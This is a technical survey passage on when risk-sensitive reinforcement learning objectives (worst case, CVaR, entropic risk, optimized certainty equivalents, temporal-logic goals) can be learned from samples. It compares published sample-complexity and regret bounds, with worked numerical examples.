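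An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if there is an algorithm that, for every accuracy ε and failure probability δ, finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, using at most N samples. The bound N can depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must hold for every MDP of that size.

The order of the conditions matters because N must be fixed before anyone knows which MDP the learner faces. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, let N depend on ε, δ, the numbers of states and actions, and the objective itself, but not on the transition probabilities. (Their printed definition names the MDP before the algorithm. Taken literally, it would allow a different algorithm for each MDP, including one that outputs the right policy without data, but their proofs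 use the same algorithm for every MDP.) Some authors also require N to grow no faster than a polynomial in these quantities, but Yang and colleagues ask only whether a finite N exists.

Convergence is weaker than a PAC guarantee. An algorithm that converges in every MDP gives no PAC guarantee if the time it takes has no upper limit across MDPs.

Learnability can also depend on how the learner gets its samples. A generative model is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. An ordinary agent can only continue from its current state or restart. The impossibility proofs below hold even when the learner has a generative model, so they also hold for ordinary agents.

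### Why no amount of data settles the worst case

Suppose an action causes a disaster and returns 0 with probability p, and otherwise returns 100. If the objective is the worst possible return, the action scores 100 when p is zero but 0 when p is one in a billion.

The chance of seeing no disaster in N trials is (1 − p)^N. To see at least one with 95% probability, the learner needs

N ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

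That is 2,995 trials for p = 0.001 and about 3 million for one in a million. For any N, some disasters are so rare that they will almost certainly not occur in N trials. After N trials without a disaster, the learner cannot tell whether one is possible, so it could be wrong whether it reports 100 or much less. It can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/N.

Choosing a policy is no easier than estimating a value. Suppose one of two actions is safe and the other causes a disaster with probability p, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Until a disaster occurs, the two actions look the same and the learner has to guess. For any guessing rule, at least one of the two possible assignments makes the learner wrong at least half the time. To keep the failure probability at or below δ, the number of trials N must therefore satisfy ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which for δ = 0.05 means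 at least about 2.3/p trials.

No finite number of samples is enough to learn an objective if an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can move its value by a fixed amount. Suppose two MDPs differ only in where a fraction p of the probability goes after each action. If both are simulated with the same random numbers, each sample differs between them with probability at most p. All N samples then agree with probability at least 1 − Np, which is 99% for 10,000 samples and a p of one in a million. When the samples agree, a learner gives the same answer for both MDPs, so if the correct answers are far apart, it must be wrong in at least one of them.

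This argument does not apply to the expected return, because the expected return changes continuously with the probabilities. The action above has a mean of 100(1 − p), so a disaster lowers the mean by more than 1 only if p exceeds 0.01, and about 300 trials will probably reveal a disaster that common. A disaster lowers CVaR at α = 0.05 by 1 once p reaches 0.0005, which takes about 6,000 trials to detect. With entropic risk at β = 0.1, the same drop occurs once p reaches about 5 in a million, which takes about 630,000 trials to detect. The worst case falls from 100 to 0 for any positive p, however small.

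An agent can still learn the worst case in a weaker sense. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study it as the limit of nested CVaR as α goes to 0. They give an algorithm whose total regret stays below a constant, however many runs it makes. This works because the worst case depends only on which next states can occur, so the agent has nothing more to learn once it has seen them all. But the constant depends on the smallest probabilities in the process, which the agent does not know. They also note that they cannot construct confidence intervals for a minimum, so it is hard to tell when the algorithm should stop.

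### Nested OCEs need a finite penalty

Each optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) has the form max over η of η + E[u(X − η)]. The examples so far used functions u that are finite everywhere, but the definition also allows u to be −∞ below some point −ξ, which rules out any η more than ξ above a possible return. The worst-case return is one such OCE. If u(t) is 0 for t ≥ 0 and −∞ for t < 0, then η cannot exceed the lowest possible return, so the OCE equals that return.

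*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, by Oliver Mortensen and Mohammad Sadegh Talebi, determines which optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs) are PAC-learnable in discounted MDPs with rewards between 0 and 1. It studies nested objectives, where the agent applies the OCE at every step. The learnable OCEs are those whose utility function u(t) is finite at every t, plus some for which u reduces the OCE to the expected return.

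The impossibility theorem requires that u is −∞ somewhere and that u(t) < t for some positive t. If u fails only the second condition, u(t) = t for all t ≥ 0. One can then set η at or below the lowest possible return, so that X − η is never negative and the infinite penalty never applies. This gives a score of η + E[X − η] = E[X], the most any OCE can reach.

Entropic risk, CVaR with α above 0, and the mean minus half the variance (in its OCE form) all pass the test. The logarithm fails it, although it looks much milder than the worst case. Let u(t) = ln(1 + t), which is −∞ for t ≤ −1, and consider the action that returns 0 with probability p and 100 otherwise. If p is zero, its OCE score is 100. If p is positive, η must stay below 1 to avoid an infinite penalty when the return is 0, so the score is at most 1 + ln 100 ≈ 5.6, no matter how small p is.

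The general proof follows the same steps. Write R for 1/(1−γ), the return from earning 1 at every step. The process moves from its start either to a state that pays 1 forever or, with probability p, to one that pays 0 forever. With p = 0, the starting value is γR. With any positive p, η cannot exceed ξ, so the value is at most γ(ξ + u(R − ξ)). The gap is at least

γ · (R − ξ − u(R − ξ)),

which is positive for large R and does not contain p. (The article leaves out the last term, but the conclusion stands.) As p shrinks, the number of samples needed to tell the two cases apart grows without limit. For policies, Mortensen and Talebi add a second action that always leads to the good state, as in the guessing problem above.

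The proof works only if the discount factor is close enough to 1 for returns to exceed ξ. If ξ is larger than R, no return can fall far enough below η to reach the infinite penalty. With γ = 0.99, for example, u(t) = 200 · ln(1 + t/200) never reaches it, since R is 100 and u(−100) is about −139. The characterization therefore applies to functions that must work at every discount factor, and a designer who knows the range of returns can choose a function whose infinite penalty lies outside that range.

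The proof that finite functions are learnable uses a simple algorithm. It samples every state-action pair equally often, estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies, and solves the nested Bellman equation as if the estimates were exact. For a fixed policy, the resulting error in value is at most γ/(1−γ) times the largest value, over all states, actions and thresholds η between 0 and R, of

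| Σ (q(s′ | s, a) − q̂(s′ | s, a)) · u(V(s′) − η) |,

where q̂ is the estimated probability and V the policy's true value. The sum is the gap between the true average of u(V(s′) − η) and its average over the samples. When u is finite, this quantity has a limited range. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the sample average of such a quantity is likely to stray from the true average, then gives a sufficient number of samples. For one pair and one η, that number is 2 · u(−R)² · ln(2/δ)/ε².

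The best η depends on the data, so Mortensen and Talebi apply the inequality to a whole grid of thresholds at once, relying on the limited slope of u between grid points. The algorithm must then turn values into a policy, and acting on values within ε of the optimum loses at most 2γε/(1−γ). The number of samples depends on u only through its value and slope at −R, and it becomes infinite exactly when u(−R) does.

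Mortensen and Talebi remark that the impossibility also holds for static OCEs, which apply the measure once, to the total return. Their process has only one random transition, so one can calculate its static value directly and find the same kind of gap. The positive result for static OCEs needs a different argument.

### Scores that the early part of a run decides

Yang and colleagues assign a bounded score to every infinite run and maximize the average score. The score may depend on the whole sequence of states and actions, so a utility of the return is a special case. They prove that the objective is PAC-learnable if the score is *uniformly continuous*, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

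The proof turns the problem into one with a finite horizon. Choose H so that later events change the score by at most ε/3. Cut every run after H steps, complete it with some fixed state and action repeated forever, and use the score of the completed run. Next, let the state be the entire history so far, and pay the score as a single reward at step H. This is an ordinary finite-horizon problem, for which Dann and colleagues (2019) had already published a PAC algorithm. A policy within ε/3 of the best for the new score is within ε of the best for the original, because replacing one score by the other costs up to ε/3 for the learned policy and again for the optimal one. (The article divides ε into two parts, which leaves out one of the three errors.)

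This shows that a finite number exists, but the construction is impractical because even 10 states, 5 actions and 20 steps give about 10³⁴ histories. For a utility of the return, the state and the reward collected so far can replace the history.

Any continuous utility of a discounted return meets the condition if rewards are bounded, because late rewards barely change the return. This includes the square root, which Wu and Xu's rounding guarantee does not cover. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, rewards after step 917 change the square root of the return by less than 0.1.

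The theorem also completes the argument that static OCEs can be learned from samples when u is finite. For each η, u(G − η) is then bounded and continuous, so an agent can learn a near-optimal policy for it. A finite grid of values of η is enough because u has bounded slope over the range of returns. The agent can then estimate the score of each resulting policy and keep the best.

Yang and colleagues also give a computational version of this result. If a program can calculate the score of a run to any desired accuracy, the objective is PAC-learnable with finite computation. This is because the program must produce each approximation after reading only a finite part of the run, which makes the score uniformly continuous.

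Any continuous objective can be learned from samples, but some discontinuous ones can be learned too. Their counterexample gives a score of 0 to one particular sequence that never settles into a repeating pattern, and 1 to every other sequence. This score is discontinuous, but any stationary policy earns 1 with certainty in a finite MDP, so there is nothing to learn. They know of no objective in use that resembles it.

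Discontinuous scores can prevent learning in linear temporal logic, a formal language for goals such as "eventually reach the exit" or "never enter the danger zone". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that the probability of satisfying a formula is PAC-learnable if and only if whether a run satisfies it can always be determined within some fixed number of steps. This condition holds for "stay upright for 100 steps" but not for "always stay upright".

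In their example, the agent starts in a waiting state and wants to reach a goal eventually. One action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The other leads to a trap with the same probability, and the agent can't leave either the goal or the trap. Over an infinite run, however small p is, repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, while repeating the wrong one reaches it with probability 0. The agent can't tell the actions apart until it leaves the waiting state, which takes about 1/p steps on average. If runs were limited to 100 steps and p were one in a million, the right action would succeed only about once in 10,000 runs, so choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

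Yang and colleagues used this example to test several published algorithms for such goals, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9 rose steeply as p fell. An engineer who does not know p therefore cannot tell from the number of samples whether the training was long enough.

### Infinite penalties and endless deadlines

Mortensen and Talebi's counterexample depends on one random step, and it would pose the same kind of problem with a longer or shorter future. The difficulty comes from an infinite penalty, which makes an event matter however improbable it is. In the temporal-logic example, every score is 0 or 1, and the difficulty comes from the infinite horizon, because an event that never stops mattering has infinitely many chances to happen. In both cases, an arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities can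 change the value by a fixed amount.

Discounting solves only the problem with time. The worst discounted return is not learnable, even though the discounted return is a uniformly continuous function of the run. This is consistent with the 2023 theorem, which covers averages of a bounded score, not minimums.

Assuming more about the environment can restore a guarantee. The 2021 article cites an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that works if the user supplies the smallest nonzero transition probability, p_min. The same assumption would make the worst case learnable. With S states and A actions there are at most S²A possible transitions, and ln(S²A/δ)/p_min samples of each state-action pair reveal all of them with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10 states, 5 actions, p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, that is about 9,200 samples per pair. But the assumption is hard to defend when disasters are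 rare, because the designer would have to know beforehand how rare the rarest one can be.

Another way is to change the objective. In 2017, Littman and colleagues proposed a variant of temporal logic in which each "always" or "eventually" expires with a fixed probability at every step. The 2023 article proves that these objectives are PAC-learnable. If a single "always" expires with probability 0.01 per step, events after step 459 can change the score by at most 0.01, so even a disaster that late hardly counts.

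### Thresholds, heavy tails and value at risk

A threshold utility is 1 if the return reaches a target c and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of success. Over a finite horizon, the jump from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent learning, because the first H steps determine the utility completely. Over an infinite discounted run, the jump can make the objective unlearnable. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every step gives a reward of 1, except in the trap from the temporal-logic example, where the reward is 0. The highest possible return is 100. With c = 100, the agent succeeds only if it never enters the trap, even at step 10,000, when the lost reward would barely change the return. Scaling the rewards extends the example to any positive target. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp avoids the problem. If the utility rises linearly from 0 at a return of 99.9 to 1 at 100, events after step 917 change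 it by at most 0.1.

Both positive theorems also rely on bounded quantities. If losses can be arbitrarily large, even the expected return is unlearnable, since a loss of 100/p with probability p lowers the mean by 100 however small p is. The expected return becomes learnable if the average squared return is known to be at most σ². A loss L with probability p must then satisfy pL² ≤ σ², so its effect on the mean, pL, is at most σ√p, which goes to zero as p does.

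Exponential utility needs a stronger assumption. If a process returns −200 with probability one in 8 million and 0 otherwise, the loss adds only 0.005 to the average squared return, but with β = 0.1 it lowers the certainty equivalent from 0 to −41. Every increasing concave utility function falls without limit as losses grow, so an agent that is risk-averse at all levels needs a known limit on its losses or on how likely large ones are. A utility function that levels off for large losses doesn't need such a limit, but it makes the agent almost indifferent between a large loss and a far larger one.

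The argument about small changes also applies to value at risk (VaR), although neither theorem does, because VaR is neither an OCE nor the average of a score. Suppose an agent with α = 0.05 chooses between a sure 5 and a gamble that returns 0 with probability q and 10 otherwise. The gamble's VaR is 10 if q is at most 0.05, and 0 if q is any higher. In either case, the wrong choice lowers the VaR by 5. Telling q = 0.05 from q = 0.051 with 95% confidence takes about 500,000 trials, and a difference one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many, so no fixed number of trials is enough for every q. Hau and colleagues' method for learning quantiles still converges, but there is no limit on how long it can take.

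The failure occurs only at levels where the quantile jumps, and when the horizon is finite, the agent can avoid it by accepting a slightly larger α. For any target z, the probability that the return falls below z is the average of a score that is 1 when it does and 0 otherwise, and the agent can learn this average to any accuracy. It can therefore find a policy whose VaR at level 0.06 is at least as high as the best achievable at 0.05. Similar slack helps with the worst case, where the agent can replace the lowest possible return with a return that all but a small fraction α of runs will reach. In the example with a single risky action, N trials without a bad outcome support such a claim for an α of about 3/N.

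## How many samples learning takes

An objective can be learnable in principle and still need more samples than anyone could collect. The number needed is well understood for the expected return. With S states, A actions, H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy within ε of the best takes about H⁴SA/ε² samples. This bound and those below omit constant factors and logarithms. The bound contains ε² because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many. Some risk-sensitive objectives need only slightly more samples than the expected return, but exponential utility can need millions of times as many.

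### With a simulator or by acting

Unlike a learner with a simulator, an agent that learns by acting can sample only the states it reaches, and its mistakes lower the value it achieves while learning. Regret measures this loss over K runs as the sum of the gaps between the best policy's value and the value of the policy the agent used in each run.

The regret of an agent that never improves grows in proportion to K, the number of runs. If the regret is instead at most C√K, the average loss per run is at most C/√K, which falls to ε after C²/ε² runs. A policy drawn at random from those used so far is then within ε of the best on average, so a regret bound also gives a sample bound.

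For the expected return, the lowest regret that any algorithm can guarantee is of order H√(SAT), where T = KH is the total number of steps. This regret converts to a sample size of order H⁴SA/ε² steps, the same order as with a simulator.

### General utility functions with a simulator

Wu and Xu give one algorithm for each setting. With a simulator, the learner requests n samples for every combination of state, action and step. It rounds the rewards to a grid of width w, then records how often each next state and each rounded reward occur. Treating these frequencies as the true probabilities, it works backwards over states and totals of past rewards. It uses the same samples for every total, so tracking the totals on the grid does not multiply the number of samples.

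If the slope of the utility function never exceeds κ, the resulting policy falls short of the best by an amount of order

Hκw + H³κ/√n.

The first term comes from rounding and the second from sampling. Keeping both near ε requires w ≈ ε/(Hκ) and n ≈ H⁶κ²/ε². There are HSA combinations to sample, so the total number of samples is of order H⁷SAκ²/ε² in the first version of the article.

This is H³κ² times the number of samples needed for the expected return. The factor κ² partly reflects the scale of the utility function. Doubling U doubles every loss, so reaching the same ε takes four times as many samples. Wu and Xu attribute part of the factor H³ to continuous rewards, whose distributions are harder to estimate than transition probabilities. In their proof, if all rewards already lie on the grid, the agent can use the computed policy without rounding. The sampling error is then of order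 H²κ/√n, and the total falls to H⁵SAκ²/ε².

Chávez and Li remove the remaining factor of H for rewards that depend only on the state and action. Wu and Xu allow for an error of order Hκ/√n at each of the H steps and add up these errors. But the steps cannot all vary that much, because their variances add up to the variance of the final utility, which is at most about (Hκ)². The typical standard deviation per step is therefore κ√H instead of Hκ. The total error is then of order H^1.5 · κ/√n, and the number of samples is of order H⁴SAκ²/ε². With κ = 1, this equals the optimal order for the expected return.

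The proof needs a policy whose action probabilities change gradually with the total reward so far, but an optimal policy can switch actions abruptly. The proof therefore uses a randomized policy that makes better actions much more likely than worse ones. The action probabilities of a nearly optimal policy of this kind can still change very steeply, but the number of samples depends only logarithmically on that steepness.

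### Exploring by optimism

An agent without a simulator has to decide which uncertain actions to try. If it always took the action with the best results so far, a few unlucky samples could make it abandon a good action permanently. Most algorithms with regret bounds avoid this through optimism, which means that the agent assigns each action the highest value that is plausible given the data. The agent then either does well because the value is right or, if the value is too high, collects samples that will correct it.

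Wu and Xu's second algorithm adds a bonus of about Hκ/√N to the estimated value of an action, where N is the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state at that step. With H = 100 and κ = 1, the bonus is 10 after 100 tries and 1 after 10,000. The bonus does not depend on the past total.

The bonus is also why the regret grows only with the square root of K. With high probability, the optimistic value is at least the true optimal value, so the loss in a run is at most the gap between the optimistic value and the policy's true value. That gap comes mostly from the bonuses along the run. Over N tries of one action, the bonuses add up to Hκ(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N), or about 2Hκ√N.

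The regret bound in the first version has two main terms, of order κ√(H³SAT) and √(H⁴S²ATκ(λ + η)). The first is κ√H times the best possible regret for the expected return. The second comes from the grid and requires every reward to have a probability density of at most η, with slope at most λ. While learning, the agent runs policies that are far from optimal, and their values can jump between almost identical totals. Rewards with a smooth density spread out the total, which evens out these jumps. The condition excludes rewards such as the 0 or 4 in the coin example, but those already lie on a grid, so they don't cause this difficulty.

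In the December 2024 revision, Wu and Xu add a lower bound on regret for the risk-sensitive case. Their algorithm's regret matches this bound up to a small polynomial factor.

### The exponential cost of exponential utility

Fei and colleagues measure regret in certainty equivalents, which are in units of reward. They give two optimistic algorithms for exponential utility. One recalculates its value estimates from all stored data before every run, and the other updates its estimates after each step, as Q-learning does.

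For a risk-averse agent, both algorithms estimate the average of e^(−βX), where X is the reward still to come. (The article uses the opposite sign for β.) A lower average means a higher certainty equivalent, so an optimistic agent subtracts the bonus before taking the logarithm. With β = 0.1 and H = 100, the average lies between e^(−10), about 0.000045, and 1. Suppose an agent has tried an action 10,000 times, for a bonus of about 0.01, and has measured an average of 0.001, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 69. The true average could be as high as 0.011, which corresponds to 45, or as low as 0.000045, which corresponds to 100. The optimistic agent uses 100, so 10,000 tries have not lowered its valuation of the action.

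The resulting regret bounds contain the factor e^(3βH²). The exponent contains H² because the proof converts between exponentials and certainty equivalents at every step, and each conversion can multiply the error by e^(βH). In 2021 Fei, Yang, Chen and Wang reduced the factor to e^(βH) by using a Bellman equation for the exponentials themselves. For β = 0.1 and H = 10, the factor falls from about 10 trillion to 2.7.

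No algorithm can avoid exponential growth in the number of samples altogether. Suppose one action always returns 100, while another returns 0 with probability p and 100 otherwise. With β = 0.1 and p = e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, the second action's certainty equivalent is 93 instead of 100. The learner needs to try this action about 66,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing a return of 0 at least once. If the returns of 100 are replaced with 200, p = e^(−20) lowers the certainty equivalent by the same amount, and the learner needs about 1.5 billion trials.

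Fei and colleagues turn a similar choice between actions into a lower bound on regret that grows as e^(β(H−1)/2). Converting regret into samples squares this factor, which gives about e^(βH), as in the example. Hu and Leung (2023), in *A Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bound for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, put the best earlier bounds at

- upper: (e^(βH) − 1)/β · H√(SAT)
- lower: (e^(β(H−1)/2) − 1)/β · √(SAT).

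They call the exponential gap between the two bounds unsatisfactory. *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* (2022) corrects the lower bound of Fei and colleagues and proves another lower bound, of order (e^(βH/6) − 1)/(βH) · H√(SAT), for one sign of β. The new bound has a smaller exponent, but as β approaches 0 it becomes the known bound for the expected return.

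The upper bound is uninformative until it drops below KH, because even an agent that learns nothing has a regret of at most KH. With β = 0.1, H = 100, 10 states and 5 actions, this takes about 2 × 10¹⁶ steps. As β approaches 0, the number of steps falls to about 5 × 10⁹.

### Utility units and reward units

These results seem to contradict the bounds for general utility functions. The risk-averse exponential utility U(x) = (1 − e^(−βx))/β has slope e^(−βx), which is at most 1 for returns of 0 or more, so κ = 1. Wu and Xu's bound is then H⁷SA/ε², which is polynomial and does not contain β.

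Both results hold, because they measure ε in different units. Wu and Xu measure it in utility, Fei and colleagues in reward. For β = 0.1 and H = 100, very different certainty equivalents have nearly the same utility:

| Certainty equivalent | Utility |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3212 |
| 50 | 9.9326 |
| 90 | 9.9988 |
| 100 | 9.9995 |

Suppose the best policy always returns 100. A policy whose utility is within 0.1 of the best may have a utility of only 9.8995, which corresponds to a certainty equivalent of 46. A utility error of just 0.1 can therefore lower the certainty equivalent by 54.

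The conversion follows from the formula for the certainty equivalent. If v is the expected utility, then CE = −(1/β) · ln(1 − βv), and differentiating gives

dCE/dv = 1/(1 − βv) = e^(β · CE).

A small error in utility grows by this factor, which is at most e^(βH), or 22,026 in the example. To guarantee a certainty equivalent within 1 of 100, the learner must reduce the error in utility to 0.000048. That takes 440 million times as many samples as reducing it to 1.

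In general, an error of at most ε · e^(−βH) in utility guarantees an error of at most ε in reward. Substituting this into Chávez and Li's bound gives H⁴SA · e^(2βH)/ε², which is again exponential in βH. The same factor appears if we rescale U so that its slope is 1 at a return of H, because the slope at 0 is then e^(βH) and the bound contains its square through κ².

The worst case arises only if some policy has a high certainty equivalent (CE). If the highest achievable CE is 20, a small error grows only by a factor of e², or about 7. The factor can also be much smaller for other utility functions. For the square root, it is 2√CE, which is at most 20 for returns up to 100. Rewards are a better unit than utility for comparing objectives, because multiplying a utility function by 1,000 makes every error in utility 1,000 times larger without changing the agent's preferences.

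### CVaR of the total return

CVaR is already in units of reward. It belongs to a general class of objectives that are weighted averages of the quantiles of the return. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proved the first regret bounds for this class, using an optimistic algorithm.

Wang and colleagues showed how to use existing optimistic algorithms for any static OCE. The chosen algorithm is applied to pairs of states and budgets, and it gives an optimistic value for each starting budget. Before each run, the agent picks the starting budget with the highest sum of budget and optimistic value, so it uses optimistic estimates to choose the budget as well as its actions.

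They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1 and obtain a regret of order V√(SAHK), where V is the largest absolute value u takes on [−1, 1]. For CVaR, V is 1/α. In the original units, with returns up to H, the CVaR regret is 1/α times the H√(SAT) regret for the expected return. This converts to H⁴SA/(α²ε²) steps, the same order as Chávez and Li's bound with a simulator when κ is 1/α. For entropic risk, V grows as e^(βH), which is consistent with the earlier bounds.

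The factor 1/α² is still higher than necessary for static CVaR. Evaluating a single policy involves averaging the shortfall divided by α, which can be as large as H/α, and a bound based on this range gives H²/(α²ε²) runs. But only a fraction α of the runs have any shortfall, so the variance is at most about H²/α, and H²/(αε²) runs are enough. With H = 100, α = 0.05 and ε = 1, that is about 200,000 runs instead of 4 million. Wang and colleagues use the variance this way in a refined analysis for CVaR, and their bound matches the known lower bound.

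Their method can also handle processes with too many states to list. If the table of transition probabilities has rank d, meaning that d factors describe it completely, the total loss of K learned policies is of order V · H³Ad²√K, which does not include the number of states.

Chávez and Li also study risk measures in which an opponent may alter the distribution of the return within a limit. They give the first sample bounds for a limit on relative entropy, which covers entropic value at risk. The number of samples needed depends on how steeply the measure of change grows for large alterations. For some of these objectives, even the number needed to evaluate a fixed policy does not scale as the usual H³/ε².

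### Nested objectives

For nested OCEs in discounted processes, *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* gives a bound for every u that is finite everywhere. With R = 1/(1−γ) as before, learning a policy with a simulator takes at most about

R⁴SA · u(−R)²/ε²

samples, with ε in units of reward. The bound has the right dependence on S, A and ε but not on R. For the expected return it gives R⁶SA/ε², while the optimal order is R³SA/ε².

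Because of the factor u(−R)², the bound for CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100 times as large as the bound for the expected return, whatever the discount factor γ. For entropic risk with β = 0.1, the bound is 3 times as large as for the expected return when γ is 0.9, and 4.9 million times as large when γ is 0.99.

Mortensen and Talebi also list a "mean-variance" OCE, for which the bound is 36 times as large at γ = 0.9 and 2,600 times as large at γ = 0.99. The bound applies to this OCE, not to the mean minus half the variance, and the two differ once an outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1. For an even chance of 0 or 10, the OCE is 0.5, while the mean minus half the variance is −7.5.

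For nested CVaR, Mortensen and Talebi credit Deng, Khan and Zou with a better upper bound, R⁴SA/(α²ε²), and a lower bound of about R⁴SA/(αε²). Mortensen and Talebi add a lower bound of R²SA/(α²ε²), which would be higher than the other lower bound when α is very small.

The factor 1/α² in this new lower bound is doubtful. The proof uses the same kind of process as the impossibility theorem for OCEs, where p is the probability of ending in the state that pays 0 forever. For p up to α, the nested CVaR is γR(1 − p/α). If two such processes differ in value by 2ε, their probabilities differ by 2εα/(γR). Telling these probabilities apart when both are near α takes about γ²R²/(4αε²) samples, which grows as 1/α, not 1/α². The variance argument for static CVaR also applies to each step here, which suggests that a factor of 1/α is enough when ε is small.

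The largest recent improvement is for nested entropic risk. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) lowers the exponential factor in the upper bound from e^(2βR) to e^(βR), which matches the known lower bound. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound falls by a factor of 22,000. The algorithm is the same as before, so the gain comes entirely from a better analysis.

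A one-step calculation shows why to expect a factor of e^(βR). Let m be the average of e^(−βX), where X lies between 0 and R. Since e^(−βX) is at most 1, its variance is at most m, so N samples estimate m with an error of about √(m/N). Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives an error of about 1/(β√(mN)) in the certainty equivalent. Since m can be as small as e^(−βR), reaching an error of ε can take about e^(βR)/(β²ε²) samples. If the error in m were 1/√N regardless of m, the factor would be e^(2βR).

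Bahrami and colleagues also cite Essakine and Vernade (2026), who derive tight bounds for entropic risk when the horizon is finite and the agent collects its samples along whole runs.

### Nested objectives without a simulator

Learning a nested objective by acting can be much harder than learning it with a simulator. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the nested value depends on a loss that follows four unlucky transitions in a row, each with probability 0.1. With a simulator, about 30 samples at each of the four states will probably reveal these transitions. An agent that starts each run from the beginning reaches the loss only once in 10,000 runs on average.

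*Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures* (2023) expresses this difficulty with Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a risk measure can change when the distribution changes. Its upper bound on regret contains the product of these constants over the steps of a run. For CVaR the constant is 1/α, so with α = 0.5 the product over ten steps is 1,024. If the best action in every state beats the others by at least a fixed margin, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of runs, but the bound then contains the square of such products.

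The article also proves a lower bound of order H√(SAT), times a constant that depends on the measure. The proof uses a process in which the agent may wait in its starting state before moving through a tree of states to a good or a bad final state. This process is hard to learn because the agent may have to try many combinations of state, action and time to find the one that slightly raises the chance of reaching the good state.

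*Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) covers nested OCEs with a finite horizon. The regret of its algorithm, OCE-VI, scales as well as possible with the numbers of runs and actions.

### The bounds side by side

Table entries containing ε are sample counts, and those containing T are regret. R is 1/(1−γ). A dash means the sources above give no explicit formula for the objective.

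| Objective | Setting | Upper bound | Lower bound | Unit of error | Source of upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility with slope up to κ | Simulator, H steps | H⁷SAκ²/ε² | H⁴SA/ε² for the expected return | Utility | Wu and Xu |
| Same, with rewards fixed by state and action | Simulator, H steps | H⁴SAκ²/ε² | H⁴SA/ε² for the expected return | Utility | Chávez and Li |
| Utility with slope up to κ | Acting, H steps | κ√(H³SAT) + √(H⁴S²ATκ(λ + η)) | – | Utility | Wu and Xu |
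| Exponential utility | Acting, H steps | (e^(βH) − 1)/β · H√(SAT) | (e^(β(H−1)/2) − 1)/β · √(SAT) | Reward | Earlier work, cited by Hu and Leung |
| Static CVaR | Acting, H steps | (1/α) · H√(SAT); less with the refined analysis | – | Reward | Wang and colleagues |
| Nested OCE, u finite | Simulator, discounted | R⁴SA · u(−R)²/ε² | Grows as SA/ε² | Reward | Mortensen and Talebi |
| Nested CVaR | Simulator, discounted | R⁴SA/(α²ε²) | R⁴SA/(αε²); the proposed R²SA/(α²ε²) is doubtful | Reward | Deng, Khan and Zou |
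| Nested entropic risk | Simulator, discounted | R² · min(S, R²) · SA · e^(βR)/(β²ε²) | SA · e^(βR)/(β²ε²) | Reward | Bahrami and colleagues |

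## Learning with return distributions and neural networks

The bounds above grow with the number of states, so they give no useful guarantee for a robot with camera input or a program that plays a game from screen images. In such problems, a neural network estimates values for states the agent has never visited. Researchers have mainly tried to learn risk-averse policies with these networks by training them to predict the whole distribution of the return or by adjusting the policy directly to raise its CVaR.

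### Predicting a distribution instead of a mean

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos set out in 2017, keeps a distribution where the Bellman equation keeps an average. Let G(s, a) be the random return from taking action a in state s and following a fixed policy afterwards. Then

G(s, a) has the same distribution as r + γ · G(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there. In the coin example, an agent that always gambles gets 0 or 5 at the second step. Adding the first reward of 0 or 4 gives 0, 4, 5 or 9, each with probability ¼.

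A network often represents the distribution by N quantiles, at the levels 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on. After each observed step, the algorithm discounts the quantiles of the next state, adds the reward, and compares the results with its current estimates. To learn the 5% quantile, it raises the estimate by 0.05 units when a sampled value lies above it and lowers it by 0.95 units when one lies below. The estimate settles where 5% of the values lie below it. Quantiles learned this way can be in the wrong order. To prevent this, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses a network that outputs the lowest quantile and the nonnegative gaps between successive quantiles.

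Replacing a distribution of width L by N such points moves it by at most L/(2N) in Wasserstein distance. If each reward varies over a range of Δ, the return over the last h steps has a width of at most hΔ. Summing the errors over H steps gives H(H+1)Δ/(4N), about half the bound that Marthe and colleagues proved. For their 70-step chain, the sum is 1.24, close to the error they measured. With discounting, the total is at most R²Δ/(2N), where R = 1/(1−γ). The error in CVaR can be 1/α times as large, so for γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 and rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an error below 1 would take 100,000 quantiles, far more than practical networks use.

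If N is small, the quantiles can completely miss a rare disaster. With 200 quantiles, the lowest is at the 0.25% level, so a loss with probability 0.1% affects none of them, however large it is. If the loss is 10,000, it lowers the true mean by 10 and the true CVaR at α = 0.05 by 200, but neither change appears in the quantiles, even if they are learned perfectly.

### Why the best CVaR in each state is not enough

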